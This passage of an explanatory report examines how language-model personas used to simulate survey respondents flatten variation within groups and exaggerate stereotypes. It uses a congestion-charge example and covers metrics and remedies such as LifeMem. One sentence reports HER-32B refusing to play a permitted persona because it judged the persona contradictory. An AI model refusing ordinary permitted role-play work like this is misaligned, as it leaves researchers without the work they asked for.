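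This comparison did not include human answers, and a population sorted by star sign may be varied without resembling that of any city. The comparison helps an analyst who wants to collect possible objections to a congestion charge, but not one who wants to know how many people hold each objection.

### Does training reward the likeliest answer?

Wang and colleagues also found flattening. Answers from all four models varied less than people's on every question, by nearly every measure. Among 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. Simulated non-binary people kept describing how others ignored their pronouns, whereas one real participant reported using both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, did not solve the problem. GPT-4's wording became as varied as people's only at a temperature where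 its sentences turned into nonsense, and even then its answers varied less in meaning.

Wang and colleagues argue that the way models are trained rewards likely answers and so erases minority views within a group. During training, a model predicts the next word, and the penalty for each prediction, called cross-entropy loss, is larger the less probability the model gave to the word that came next.

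The argument is incomplete. Suppose that in the training text 70% of pensioners oppose a road charge and 30% support it. If the model gives "oppose" a probability of *p*, its average loss is

*L*(*p*) = −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

The loss is smallest, at 0.61, when *p* is exactly 0.7. A model that was 99% sure of "oppose" would have a loss of 1.39. So a model minimizes cross-entropy by getting the proportions right, including the minority's share. Flattening can still happen if the minority seldom writes anything, if the model learns the proportions badly, or if the program always picks the most likely answer.

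Other kinds of training do favour the majority. Suppose the model's reward is instead the share of people who gave the answer it chose. Its average reward is 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 1, so the model does best by always opposing the charge. Ziaei trained a small model with this kind of reward, based on real answers from the same country. Accuracy rose from 38% to 48%, but the standard deviation of the model's answers fell from 73% of the human figure to 21%.

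Using a single best guess for each persona has a similar effect. A predictor that gives each persona its average answer keeps the variance between personas but loses all the variance among people who share one. When the persona is only a demographic label, that label determines every simulated person's answers. Ziaei attributes this to cross-entropy, but it happens when a predictor has to give a single answer, as an agent does when the program always selects the most likely one.

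### What post-training removes

A base model, trained only on raw text, continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually by training it on examples of instructions and good responses, then rewarding answers that people or other models rate as better. Ziaei followed one family of models through this process, collecting 10,000 answers from the same survey personas at each stage. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the simulated answers as a percentage of the standard deviation of the human answers.

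| Training completed | Exact answers matched | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text only | 50.3% | 121% | 122% |
| Instruction examples | 51.2% | 81% | 43% |
| Preferred answers | 49.7% | 86% | 49% |
| Rewards for checkably correct answers | 50.6% | 83% | 45% |

Instruction examples removed about half the spread and hardly improved accuracy. They also opened a gap between the Western countries and the others, which included Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil. The base model was somewhat too varied, and its wrong answers were further off, so part of its variety was probably noise. Even so, its overall distribution of answers was closer to the human one than any other model's in the study. The test used only six questions, all in English. A different model family showed almost no gap between the two groups of countries.

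Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, had already tested whether post-training reduces diversity on subjects far from politics. They asked models which colour they associated with words such as "chalk", and whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. In the colour test, each simulated person answered twice, which helped to separate real differences between individuals from inconsistency. If two people's answers differ more from each other than from their own earlier answers, the two probably have different associations. If both differences are about the same size, the population only looks diverse because each person answers inconsistently.

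One study compared five pairs of small open models. In most pairs, both models could already follow instructions, but only one had also been trained on preferred answers. That model was usually less diverse, though the Gemma family was a partial exception. The similarity task was used to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of a word. Preference training lowered this probability by about 8 percentage points. Among people, it was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians, and most models were far below both, so preference training accounted for only part of the shortfall. Demographic personas did little to close the gap, and random sentences from Wikipedia increased diversity more.

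The two studies differ on which training stage causes the loss of variation. Murthy and colleagues found that preference training reduced variation further, whereas in Ziaei's models it restored a little. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that the loss grows with each stage. In one of its examples of low variation, an instruction-tuned model asked repeatedly for a random whole number from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78% of calls.

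Post-training can also exaggerate differences between groups, which is the other part of stereotype flattening. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three base models and their post-trained versions answer 59 questions about economics as Democrats, Republicans, Protestants and members of other groups. The differences between groups were about 70% of their real size in the base models and about twice their real size in the post-trained ones. The post-trained models were also worse at reproducing which groups gave similar answers and which gave very different ones.

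One explanation is that post-training gives the model a single character, the helpful assistant, which then plays every citizen. Grief-Albert and colleagues offer this as a theory and acknowledge a simpler alternative, that post-training makes all output less varied. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

The problem persists in models newer than those Wang and colleagues tested in the summer of 2023. In Ziaei's comparison, the newer GPT-5.4-mini kept 65% of the human spread, against 58% for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 87%, but matched fewer real answers than either. In the 2026 benchmark *When Synthetic Users Fail*, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. Larger models may not help either, since *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found that larger models in one family exaggerated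 personality traits more than smaller ones did. None of these newer studies had outsiders imitate a group, so they don't show whether misportrayal has become less common.

Builders could use base models instead. *SimBench* found that these are generally more accurate on questions that divide people, whereas instruction-tuned models do better where people agree. But according to *The Chameleon's Limit*, base models can't reliably follow an instruction to play a persona, so Grief-Albert and colleagues had to give their base models an interview to continue. Developers also do not release the base versions of their most capable models, so most builders are left with post-trained agents.

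## Measuring flattening before the agents interact

The analyst can question her 10,000 agents one at a time, as a pollster would, before letting them share a road network. Flattening is easier to find at this stage because once the agents react to each other, an odd result could come from the personas, the traffic software or the interaction.

She needs survey answers from real people, and answers to the same questions from agents with the same profiles. Suchecki and Florès (2026) did this in *Answering the persona, not the person* with 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They built one agent from each person's recorded attributes and asked it 15 attitude questions that the person had already answered. Because every agent had a human counterpart, a difference in spread between the agents' answers and the people's could not come from a different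 mix of people.

### Spread within a group

The most direct measure of flattening is a variance ratio, calculated separately for each group:

variance ratio = *s*² / *σ*²

Here *s*² is the variance among the agents in the group and *σ*² is the variance among the real people in it. A ratio below 1 means flattening. In the congestion example with two pay groups, the variance within each group was 15 among people and 1 among agents, so the ratio is 1/15, or 0.07. Many researchers instead report the ratio of standard deviations, which is the square root (0.26 here) and makes the flattening look smaller. The human variance is also an estimate. With 50 people in a group and roughly bell-shaped answers, its standard error is about 20% of its value, so chance could explain a ratio of 0.9 but not 0.07.

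Some of the first surveys of ChatGPT produced low ratios. In 2023, political scientists gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, the profiles of 7,530 respondents to a US election survey and had it rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were fairly close to the real ones, but the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party had a standard deviation of 16 in the simulation and 31 in the survey. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) reuses these ratings and shows that if an analyst treats them as real answers and calculates a margin of error in the usual way, the resulting range contains the true average in only 3% of 33 cases. The ranges are too narrow, because the agents agree with each other, and are centred in the wrong place.

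In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) had to abandon six of 14 replications of psychology studies because GPT-3.5 gave almost the same answer every time. In one survey, the model identified as conservative in 99.6% of runs, and as liberal in 99.3% after they reversed the order of the options.

Newer models' answers vary more than that, but still much less than people's. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work. The models received profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, education, role and years in the job. Although the models were prompted to use the full answer scale, the median model's standard deviation was 55% of the human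 one on questions about work performance (a variance ratio of 0.30) and 47% on questions about engagement (0.22).

This was one survey in one small country, taken during the first COVID-19 lockdown, but other data point the same way. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports median standard-deviation ratios of 0.49, 0.63 and 0.58 on three collections of human answers, and *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated copies of real people varied less than the originals on 154 of 164 outcomes. All these ratios describe whole samples, so strictly they show homogenization. If differences between groups have not shrunk as much, the spread within groups must be even smaller than these ratios suggest.

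A ratio of 1 does not make the agents realistic. The drivers from the first section whose limits ran from £4 to £24 had exactly the right variance and the wrong average. The Wasserstein distance reflects both kinds of error. It is the average amount by which the agents' answers would have to move to match the human distribution:

*W* = ∫ |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)| d*x*

where *F*(*x*) and *G*(*x*) are the shares of people and agents with a value of *x* or less. For the 400,000 drivers with a standard deviation of £4 and the agents with £1, the distance is £2.39, even though both averages are £10. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, use this distance to check whether a model is about equally accurate for different groups. They asked 193 people and five open models to rate 50 identity groups. All five models failed the check, which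 uses a four-fifths threshold, for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status. So a good average distance can hide a bad one for the group that a policy affects most.

More variety isn't always better. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared people's and personas' answers to seven questions about PCs and seven about mobile devices. Among people aged 60 or over with no more than primary education, 86% gave the lowest possible answer to every PC question, but none of the personas did. The real group was nearly unanimous, so an accurate simulation would have been too.

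### How much group membership explains

To detect stereotyping, the analyst needs to know how well an agent's group predicts its answer. The usual measure is eta-squared, the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

*η*² = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance)

In the congestion example, the two equally sized pay groups of real drivers average £9 and £11. Each is £1 from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 1² = 1. The variance within the groups is 15, so *η*² is 1/(1 + 15) = 1/16, or about 6%. The agents' groups average £7 and £13, so the variance between them is 3² = 9. The variance within them is 1, so *η*² is 9/(9 + 1) = 9/10, or 90%.

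Chen and colleagues call the difference between the two figures the stereotyping index:

stereotyping index = *η*²(agents) − *η*²(people)

Here it is 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84. For answers with no natural order, such as car, bus or bicycle, they use Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (group and answer are unrelated) to 1:

*V* = √( *χ*² / (*n* × (*m* − 1)) )

Here *χ*² measures how much the table of answers by group differs from what would be expected if answers were unrelated to group, *n* is the number of agents, and *m* is the number of groups or the number of possible answers, whichever is smaller.

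The earlier example of political views and confidence in banks was extreme, with an index of up to about 0.65. On a typical question, the index for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about 0.1. This was higher than the index for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so using the more capable model did not reduce flattening.

Small samples inflate *η*². If group and answer are unrelated, *k* groups among *n* agents will still produce an average *η*² of (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1). With seven political categories and 100 agents, that is 6%. Chen and colleagues compared about 100 simulated respondents per question with the full human surveys, so this inflation may explain part of the smaller gaps, but chance could not produce an index of 0.65. An analyst can avoid the problem by fitting the relationship on some agents and testing its predictions on the others, as Suchecki and Florès did.

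*η*² also can't distinguish exaggerated differences between groups from reduced variety within them. Suppose the agents' groups had the correct averages of £9 and £11 but a variance of only 1 inside each. Group membership would then explain 50% of the variance, even though the difference in averages was accurate. If the variance between groups and the variance within them shrank by the same factor, *η*² would not change. This nearly happened in the survey about PCs and mobile devices. On the PC questions, the variance between groups defined by age and education fell to 43% of the human figure and the variance within them to 39%. The agents were much flatter than people, but group membership predicted their answers only slightly better.

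The solution is to report each variance as a fraction of the human total. For Suchecki and Florès, the "group" was the entire persona, which included personal values as well as demographics:

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona, as a share of total human variance | 19% | 62% | 47% |
| Variance explained by the persona, as a share of the source's own variance | 19% | 70% | 73% |

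Gemini's answers differed more between personas, but persona explained a larger share of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers because they varied less for other reasons. Dividing the first row by the second gives a total variance of roughly 89% of the human figure for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5-mini. An analyst who checked only Gemini's total could easily have accepted it.

Personal values accounted for more than half of what the persona explained in Gemini and about 70% in GPT-5-mini, compared with about a third in people. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate. If the hospital porter's persona includes concern for the environment, the model may base his view of the charge on that and ignore his bus timetable.

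Another way to isolate a stereotype is to change one line of the persona and ask again:

shift = (average answer after the change − average answer before) / human standard deviation

When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed simulated employees into managers or the reverse, the answers shifted by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the difference of 0.46 between real managers and non-managers. Changing education level shifted answers by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44, though the latter rests on only 15 people with secondary education. Changing gender shifted answers by 0.06, where the human data showed no reliable difference. These models had lost about half the human spread, but on average they did not exaggerate group differences. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* reports that personas from different demographic groups often give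 very similar answers even when real people in those groups differ substantially. Stereotyping is therefore less universal than flattening, and analysts have to measure it for the groups and questions they care about.

### The number of answers in use

Suppose half the agents give a proposal 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5. The variance is as large as it can be, but three of the five answers are missing. The effective number of answer options reveals this:

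*E* = 1 / Σ *p*²

where *p* is the share of agents choosing each option. If all five options are equally popular, *E* is 5. If the agents split between 1 and 5, it is 2. If 80% choose one option and 5% choose each of the others, it is about 1.5.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* reports that on a US election survey, the answers of GPT-3, a model from 2020, had an almost perfect median standard-deviation ratio of 0.99. Yet GPT-3 used fewer effective options than people on 75% of the questions. On the other three collections, models did so on 94% to 99% of questions.

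*E* does not measure which options are popular, so both *E* and the average should be compared with their human values. A population in which 80% strongly support the charge and one in which 80% strongly oppose it can have the same *E*.

### The shape of the population

All these measures take one question at a time. A population can pass them on every question and still consist of a few types of agent, if everyone who supports the charge also cycles, distrusts car makers and wants higher taxes. *The Chameleon's Limit* therefore treats each agent as a point in a space with one dimension per question, and compares the distribution of these points with that of real people.

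**Coverage** is the share of real people who have at least one agent nearby:

coverage = (number of people with an agent within distance *r*) / (number of people)

The cutoff for "nearby", *r*, is the distance from each person to their *k*-th nearest human neighbour, so it is smaller where people are closer together in the data. Low coverage means some kinds of people have no counterpart in the simulation.

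**Uniformity** shows whether the agents form clumps. The analyst picks random places in the region the agents occupy and adds up the distances to the nearest agent (*U*). She then picks the same number of agents and adds up the distances from each to its nearest fellow agent (*A*):

*H* = *U* / (*U* + *A*)

*H* is about 0.5 if the agents are scattered randomly. If they form tight clumps, *A* is tiny and *H* approaches 1. If they are evenly spaced, *H* falls towards 0.

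**Complexity** is the number of independent ways in which neighbouring agents differ. Doubling the radius around a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, and quadruples it if they fill a flat surface. The local dimension works out this exponent from the distances *r*₁ to *r*ₖ to an agent's *k* nearest neighbours:

local dimension = −1 / average of ln(*r*ᵢ / *r*ₖ), for *i* = 1 to *k* − 1

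Measuring complexity shows when simulated agents all fall along a single curved line through the human data points, a failure that coverage can miss. Such a line can pass near most people, and in one illustration it scored 0.89 on coverage.

The team assembled 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, including age, income, hobbies, politics and levels of five personality traits. They drew 2,000 random combinations and discarded 856 that were incomplete or impossible, such as a five-year-old accountant. Eight models then played every persona through a 44-question personality test, 131 moral dilemmas and a written self-introduction. Answers from 2,058 Americans served as the human reference for the personality test:

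| | Effective options (of 5) | Coverage | Complexity | Uniformity (*H*) | Persona fidelity | High–low gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.69 | 1.00 | 14.4 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.36 | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.98 | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.02 | 0.44 | 5.8 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.23 | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
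| CoSER-Llama-8B | 1.36 | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 2.35 | 0.56 | 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 3.58 | 0.38 | 6.8 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 4.49 | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model came close to people on all the measures. Qwen3-4B had agents similar to 80% of the real people but only half the human complexity. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the middle answer 84% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her looked the most diverse on complexity and effective options, but almost none of the real people had a similar agent, so its variety did not match theirs. Human coverage is automatically 1.00 because the human sample is compared with itself. A fresh sample of Americans would probably score somewhat lower.

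When the team increased the population from 50 to 1,100 agents, coverage and complexity rose only slightly and the clumps became more pronounced. The team concludes that even collections of a billion or more personas would not solve the problem. The experiment stopped far short of that, but the curves give no reason to expect an improvement at larger sizes.

The last two columns of the table show a trade-off between high fidelity and a small gap. Fidelity is the correlation between the trait level in the persona (low, neutral or high) and the agent's score on that trait. The gap is the difference between the average scores of high and low personas, divided by the standard deviation within those groups. Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a gap above 6. A model can reliably follow an instruction to be extroverted by making every extrovert extremely extroverted, which leaves out mildly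 sociable people.

*The Chameleon's Limit* compares these gaps with differences between natural groups of people, where 2 counts as huge. That comparison is too harsh because the personas were told which trait level to have. Sorting people whose scores follow a bell curve into equal thirds would give a gap of about 4 between the top and bottom thirds. The gaps for Qwen3-4B and CoSER-Llama-8B are close to that figure, but those for the most faithful models are two to three times as large.

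Extra training to play characters didn't restore the variety. Further training on literary characters turned Llama-3.1-8B into CoSER-Llama-8B and reduced its coverage from 0.47 to 0.16 and its effective options from 3.36 to 1.36. In the Qwen family, similar training reduced coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. HER-32B, which had also gone through reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred responses), was more complex, but its coverage was only 0.38.

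The moral dilemmas show that homogenization can occur without stereotyping. Qwen3-4B used only 1.2 of the five answers on average, and gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas on 17 of the 131 dilemmas. But political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model. The agents agreed across party lines, so an analyst looking only for exaggerated political differences would have found nothing wrong. There were no human answers to compare with, so it isn't clear how much variety or political division to expect.

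The same experiment shows that a result on one subject may not carry over to another. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most uniform model on the personality test, used 4.27 of the five answers on the dilemmas, more than any other model. An analyst studying road charges should therefore ask the agents about travel and money.

The eight models did not include GPT, Claude or Gemini. Suchecki and Florès found a similar loss in Gemini and GPT-5-mini with a simpler measure of complexity, the participation ratio:

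participation ratio = (Σ *λ*)² / Σ *λ*²

Each *λ* is the variance along one independent pattern of answers. Fifteen unrelated questions with equal variances would give a score of 15. People's answers scored 9.67, Gemini's 5.03 and GPT-5-mini's 5.31.

### Caricature in free text

Agents also talk, and a council may want to read their objections to the charge. Answer scales can't detect caricature in those objections. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) developed the measure that later work builds on. It assesses whether a text is about the topic or mostly about the supposed speaker.

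To apply the method, the analyst generates three sets of texts. In the first, a pensioner discusses the congestion charge. In the second, an unspecified "person" discusses it, and in the third, a pensioner speaks with no assigned topic. The analyst then calculates two scores.

Individuation is how accurately a simple classifier can tell the pensioner's comments on the charge from the unspecified person's. At 50%, the classifier is guessing, and the persona has made no detectable difference. A high score is not a fault in itself, because real pensioners may have different concerns.

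For exaggeration, she finds the words that distinguish the pensioner without a topic from the person discussing the charge. A language model converts these words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction that runs from "congestion charge" to "pensioner". She then measures how far each set of texts points in that direction:

exaggeration = (*c*(pensioner on charge) − *c*(person on charge)) / (*c*(pensioner, no topic) − *c*(person on charge))

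where *c* is the average cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two directions agree. At 0, the pensioner sounds like anyone else discussing the charge. At 1, she sounds as she would if nobody had mentioned it.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on GPT-4 with 15 personas, in an online forum and in interviews. In the forum, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. For example, a nonbinary persona asked to comment on computers and electronics wrote about identity instead. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, so "an £8 charge on weekday driving" is a better prompt than "transport".

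The measure needs no human texts, so it is easy to run, but it compares the model only with itself. It can miss stereotypes that appear whatever the topic. For example, the "woman" persona scored low, yet it praised a new vacuum cleaner when given no topic. In interviews, individuation was above 95% for every persona, so the score was useless for comparing them. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for building agent simulations, includes the test among its benchmark tasks, though its reproduction also used an old model, GPT-3.5. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) instead counts words typical of one group and measures how varied the texts within a group are. Self-descriptions by nonbinary personas contained more of these words and were less varied, while those by male personas were among the most varied.

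On average, 89% of the self-introductions in *The Chameleon's Limit* stated the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. The count relied on keywords, so it could miss class implied by a job title. Still, a council worried about low-paid drivers would want to know that its agents rarely mention money. HER-32B also refused to play one persona, calling it contradictory partly because a neurotic and disagreeable person seemed unlikely to have a stable career in accounting. Variance ratios don't record such refusals.

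### Why random noise can pass

A builder could raise a low variance ratio with one line of code that adds a random number to every answer. Suppose all her agents value a trip at £10, and each morning she adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of £4 to each agent's value. On any given day, the agents' values then have the same bell curve as the real drivers' values, so the population passes every test of spread.

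With a £10 charge, half the real drivers pay on all 20 weekdays of the month, £200 in total, and the other half never pay. Half the agents also drive on any given day, so the simulation gets the amount of traffic right, but different agents drive each day. About 96% of all the agents drive on between 6 and 14 days and pay £60 to £140. No one in the simulation pays the full £200 or has given up driving, so the council would conclude that the cost is spread almost evenly.

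Asking each agent the same question several times exposes this. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between agents:

*ICC* = (*B* − *N*) / (*B* + (*k* − 1) × *N*)

If each agent answers *k* times, *B* is *k* times the variance between the agents' average answers, and *N* is the variance among one agent's own answers. The noisy drivers would score about 0. In the self-introductions, MiniMax-M2-Her scored 0.17, so about 83% of the variation in its language was noise. That helps explain why its texts were the most complex of any model but expressed their personas so weakly.

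People are inconsistent too, so a model's consistency should match the human value rather than 1. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite 0.78 for people who take such questionnaires twice, while the median model scored 0.87, so most current models are slightly too consistent. Suchecki and Florès likewise found that the variation between repeated runs was equal to only 12% of the human variation that the persona left unexplained, so running each agent more often would not restore the missing variety.

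Even noise that stays fixed for each agent can mislead. If the builder gave every agent a permanent random trip value, the *ICC* would be high and the spread would be right. But a night-shift nurse with no bus home would be as likely to have a low value as anyone else, so an exemption for night workers would appear to make no special difference. To catch this, the analyst has to check whether answers that are correlated among people are also correlated among agents.

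Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė demonstrated the problem by creating artificial respondents, drawing each answer independently at random from the real answers to that question. These respondents scored 0.997 out of 1 for matching the distribution of answers, higher than any of the 37 models, but 0.011 for matching the correlations between answers, where the best model scored 0.81. A statistical generator that also copied the human correlations did well on both measures. A classifier that identified every language model's respondents almost perfectly could not distinguish this generator's respondents from real people. But the generator needs human answers to the same questions, and the council has none about a charge that does not exist yet.

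## Reducing flattening, and correcting estimates with real respondents

Once the analyst knows that her agents are too alike, she can try to repair them so that each group varies as much as the real people in it. Or she can leave them as they are, survey some real drivers, and use the results to correct the one number she needs. Repaired agents would be useful for any question, including how drivers affect one another, but no method tested so far restores all the missing variety. Correcting the estimate has a firmer statistical basis, but it only fixes the quantity the survey measured.

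### Adding randomness

The easiest way to reduce flattening is to raise the model's temperature. Most survey simulations set it to 0.7, which *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes as a standard compromise between reproducible and varied answers.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested higher temperatures and several other remedies. One of their three data sets came from 622 Americans who answered 14 questions on subjects such as climate, taxes and veterans' care. Most of them answered again ten days later. The agents received each person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and the agents' opinions were too strongly correlated. For example, an agent's view of climate policy predicted its view of veterans' care much better than a person's does.

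The team adjusted every method's answers to match the real totals within each party, so the remaining errors came from how each agent's answers fitted together. They also let each remedy use the temperature setting that had worked best on a separate half of the respondents. These are the results for the open model Qwen3.8-27B, where 1 is the human value:

| Agents | Correlation between unrelated issues | Consistency when asked again |
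|---|---|---|
| Demographic persona | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| Higher temperature | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Instruction to hold mixed views | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| Model-written life story | 1.02 | 0.43 |
| Lasting personal differences | 1.10 | 0.95 |

The instruction and the life story almost eliminate the excess correlation in the first column, but this overstates the improvement, because the agents gave much less consistent answers than people do and random answers weaken any correlation. When the team forced the agents to be consistent, those in each party converged on that party's most common answers and the excess correlation returned.

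Over the ten days, 8.1% of people's answers moved from one side of the scale to the other. With the noisy remedies, 15–18% of the agents' answers switched sides, although nothing had happened to the agents in between. If the council's analyst used such agents to count the drivers who changed their habits after the charge began, her count would include many who would have changed without it.

Some models do not even become much noisier at a higher temperature. On Gemma 4, another open model, raising the temperature reduced the correlation between unrelated issues only from 2.03 to 1.92 times the human value.

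### Giving agents lasting differences

The last row of the table shows the team's own method. Each persona specifies how closely the agent follows politics, how important it finds six values such as tradition and security, and on which issues it is more liberal or conservative than most people who share its politics. The program draws these traits at random and keeps them fixed. Agents that follow politics less closely depart from their party's views more often, as political scientists have found in real voters.

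Most of the improvement came from the lasting disagreements. When the team replaced the traits with hobbies and daily routines, keeping the personas the same length, the error in the correlations rose from 1.68 to 2.10. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10 on the same measure, so the full method was still well short of human accuracy. On GPT-6.1-Sol, a more capable closed model, a simple instruction to hold mixed views did better than the full method when the team matched the totals within each party.

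Improving variety also did not make the agents react realistically to new information. In an earlier experiment with real people, news stories about subjects such as crime and health care shifted opinions on government spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Qwen agents with demographic personas shifted by 0.64, and agents with lasting differences shifted by 0.39 to 0.48. A simulated policy effect is also a reaction to a change, so an analyst who has fixed the spread still can't assume the effect is right.

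The traits are also random, so, like the permanent random trip values in the earlier example, they would not reflect a driver's actual circumstances.

### Choosing a better sample of personas

Another approach is to change the mix of personas in the population. Bang and colleagues reweighted demographic personas so that the population's answers matched the real totals. This hardly affected the correlation between unrelated issues, which went from 1.21 to 1.23 times the human value. Reweighting changes how many people each agent represents but not what the agent does, so if no agent would pay £18 to drive into the centre, reweighting can't produce one who would.

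A method called Anthology starts from life stories instead. A model writes the stories without instructions about whom to describe, then estimates each imaginary author's demographics, and the program matches the stories to real respondents. On Qwen this overcorrected, so that the correlation between unrelated issues was 0.66 times the human value and consistency was 59% of the human level.

Adding more attributes to each persona doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) compared two open models' answers with more than 70,000 answers from the US part of the World Values Survey. Giving personas several attributes did not clearly improve accuracy overall. Accuracy changed little on most questions, but it fell sharply on a few questions and for some underrepresented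 groups. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, larger collections of personas also did not restore variety.

Base models, where builders can get them, produce more variety than post-trained ones. But they have trouble staying in character, so they may suit a one-off survey better than a simulation of thirty days of commuting.

### LifeMem: a different history for each agent

Two retired bus drivers can have the same demographic profile even though one has just divorced and the other looks after a grandchild. In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to restore such differences with LifeMem, a system that builds each agent from one real person's history.

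The histories come from Understanding Society, a survey that has interviewed members of the same British households about once a year since 2009. The team randomly chose 100 of the 14,104 people who had taken part in all 15 rounds. They divided the survey questions into three sets, one for the starting profile, one for life events and one for testing the agents. The team never gave LifeMem people's answers to the test questions.

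Each agent remembers its life in two ways. One is a searchable store of events, in which survey answers become sentences such as "You have never had trouble falling asleep or staying asleep". When the agent faces a new question, the program scores every event:

score = similarity to the question × *e*^(−0.105 × rounds since the event)

An event therefore loses about 10% of its score with each round. The program adds the five highest-scoring events to the prompt.

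The other memory is a small set of trained weights, called a LoRA adapter, which modifies the language model for that one agent. After each round, the program trains the adapter on the person's new events, plus up to four old events at half weight so that the agent doesn't forget its past. The main model stays the same for everyone.

To measure flattening, the team calculated how often two people in the same demographic group gave different answers, and did the same for the agents. The within-group gap is the difference between these two rates, averaged over all questions. If pairs of people disagree 56% of the time and pairs of agents 20% of the time, the gap is 0.36.

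| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.556 | 0.565 | 0.556 |
| No persona, four languages | 0.345 | 0.394 | 0.344 |
| Demographic profile | 0.384 | 0.362 | 0.346 |
| Profile and warning against stereotypes | 0.407 | 0.395 | 0.342 |
| Profile expanded into a life story | 0.354 | 0.327 | 0.318 |
| Profile and whole life history | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.298 |
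| Profile and five relevant events | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.267 |
| Profile and five events from other people's lives | 0.343 | 0.316 | 0.303 |
| LifeMem | 0.289 | 0.228 | 0.252 |

LifeMem had the smallest gap on all three models, both in the first test and when the team repeated it with other samples of 100 people. Its overall distribution of answers was also the closest to the human one. Removing either of its two memories made the gap larger on every model.

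Still, much of the flattening remained. LifeMem left 75% of the gap seen with a plain demographic profile on Llama, 63% on Ministral and 73% on Qwen. The gap in the "no persona" row should roughly equal the rate at which real people disagree, because the team had switched off all randomness and agents without a persona should all give the same answer. By that measure, LifeMem's gap was still 40–52% of human disagreement.

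The warning against stereotypes read, "Do not assume that one demographic attribute determines another." It widened the gap on Llama and Ministral and narrowed it by about 1% on Qwen. Such an instruction limits what the model should assume about the hospital porter but adds no information about him.

The agents varied more when prompted in Chinese, Spanish, English and Arabic than when prompted in a single language with no persona. But the program picked the language at random for each person and question, so the variety did not reflect who the person was. On all three models, the overall distribution of answers was also much further from the human one than when the agents were given a demographic profile.

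Some of the improvement from life events may come from variety that does not match how real people differ. Events from strangers' lives achieved 55–63% of the reduction in the within-group gap that the person's own relevant events did, so a smaller gap does not prove that agents differ in the same ways as the people they represent. LifeMem did better than strangers' events on every model, which suggests that a person's own history does help.

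Training took about 2.6 seconds per agent per round on one graphics processor. At that rate, preparing 10,000 agents with 15 rounds of history would take four and a half days, which is feasible for a city. Getting the histories would be harder, because few places have followed thousands of residents for 15 years. The adapters may also memorise private details, so the team did not release them.

The test leaves some questions open for policy use. All three models were small. The reported measures cover variety within groups and the distribution of answers, but not whether LifeMem reduced exaggerated differences between groups. The agents also answered survey questions without interacting or facing a new policy.

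### Training on human answers

LifeMem trains a separate set of weights for each person. A more common approach is to fine-tune one model on many people's answers and use it for all the agents. This can make the averages more accurate, but mostly for questions like those in the training data.

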